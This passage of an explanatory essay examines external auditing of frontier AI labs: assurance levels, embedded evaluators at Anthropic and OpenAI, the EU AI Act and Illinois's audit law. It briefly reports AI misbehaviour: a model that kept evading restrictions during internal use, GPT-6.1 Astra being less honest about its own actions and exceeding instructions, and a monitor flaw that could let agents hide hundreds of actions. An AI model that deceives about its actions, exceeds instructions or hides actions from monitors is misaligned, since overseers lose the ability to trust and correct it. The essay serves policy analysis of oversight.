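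Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the lowest to be the best of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also recommends that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, which would have been useful for Grok, whose instructions changed overnight. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could benefit from more auditing. This is a reason to look for evidence that audits find problems, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

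METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to review the system that monitors its agents. The review ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in those three weeks the two researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Such a finding can defeat an argument that a model is safe because of its safeguards. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

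Financial conflicts of interest are a long-standing problem in auditing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares AI assessors with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing the company and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The paper adds that assessors may hold shares in an AI company or hope to work there later. Researchers who assess a company without its cooperation may face retaliation. At a 2024 workshop, the researcher Deb Raji listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers that auditors face (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)*, 2024).

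Even good auditors are limited by the tests available to them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that people can learn much from the results about settings that were not tested. An auditor can confirm that ten testers attempted the fraud task and one succeeded, but this does not narrow the confidence interval for the success rate.

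### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". The two companies have since carried out their promises differently.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks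 a removal was justified. These terms apply only to METR. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, conduct narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo's task is to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

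Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce accepts no payment and controls its own report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that kept evading restrictions during internal use in 2026 would have fallen under that rule before its release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

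Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics think OpenAI has broken its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments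 exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Evaluators' lack of access to staff discussions matters because, before the break-in at Hugging Face, warnings inside OpenAI did not reach the people who needed them. An evaluator who can read those discussions might find such a warning, but one who sees only selected test results probably wouldn't.

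Even full access doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He reasons that they would struggle to read everything the company produces while also designing their own tests, though he still prefers this arrangement to none. His objection is strong against any claim that METR has checked the whole company, but much weaker if METR's report states which questions it examined.

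### Legal duties to test, audit and report

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A proposal by OpenAI's leaders would have companies prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

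Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Koivula and Tlaie note that the accompanying Code of Practice specifies when developers need an independent assessment.

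These rules concern very large-scale risks, so an ordinary increase in email fraud may not count. They also partly exempt internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows the European code and a Californian law, applies to models it has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades human oversight.

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3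 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that Illinois's frontier AI law requires a developer to give its auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law also requires developers to report significant safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.

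*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. A company that promised only to run a benchmark of 520 prompts could pass by running it, even if the result proved little about rare harms. The center wants developers to publish concrete frameworks, since an auditor can't hold a company to a vague promise.

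### Whether the paperwork changes anything

Some critics regard these checks as a formality. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had led a company to withhold a model. Safety cases can also become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An AI company that has already announced a release date could easily make the same mistake.

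In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to exceed its instructions. This is a counterexample to the finding about withheld models. However, OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the decision. Mowshowitz reports that Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Companies may find it harder to withhold a model that customers would love but that would also help fraudsters.

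Brundage and colleagues also fear that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They recommend a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, as exists for financial auditors in the United States. A simpler safeguard is for the company to tell its auditor, before testing starts, which results would stop the release. In the fraud case, it could commit to delaying the chatbot if more than five of 100 testers succeeded. If the company can't name any result that would change its decision, the critics' objection applies to its safety case.
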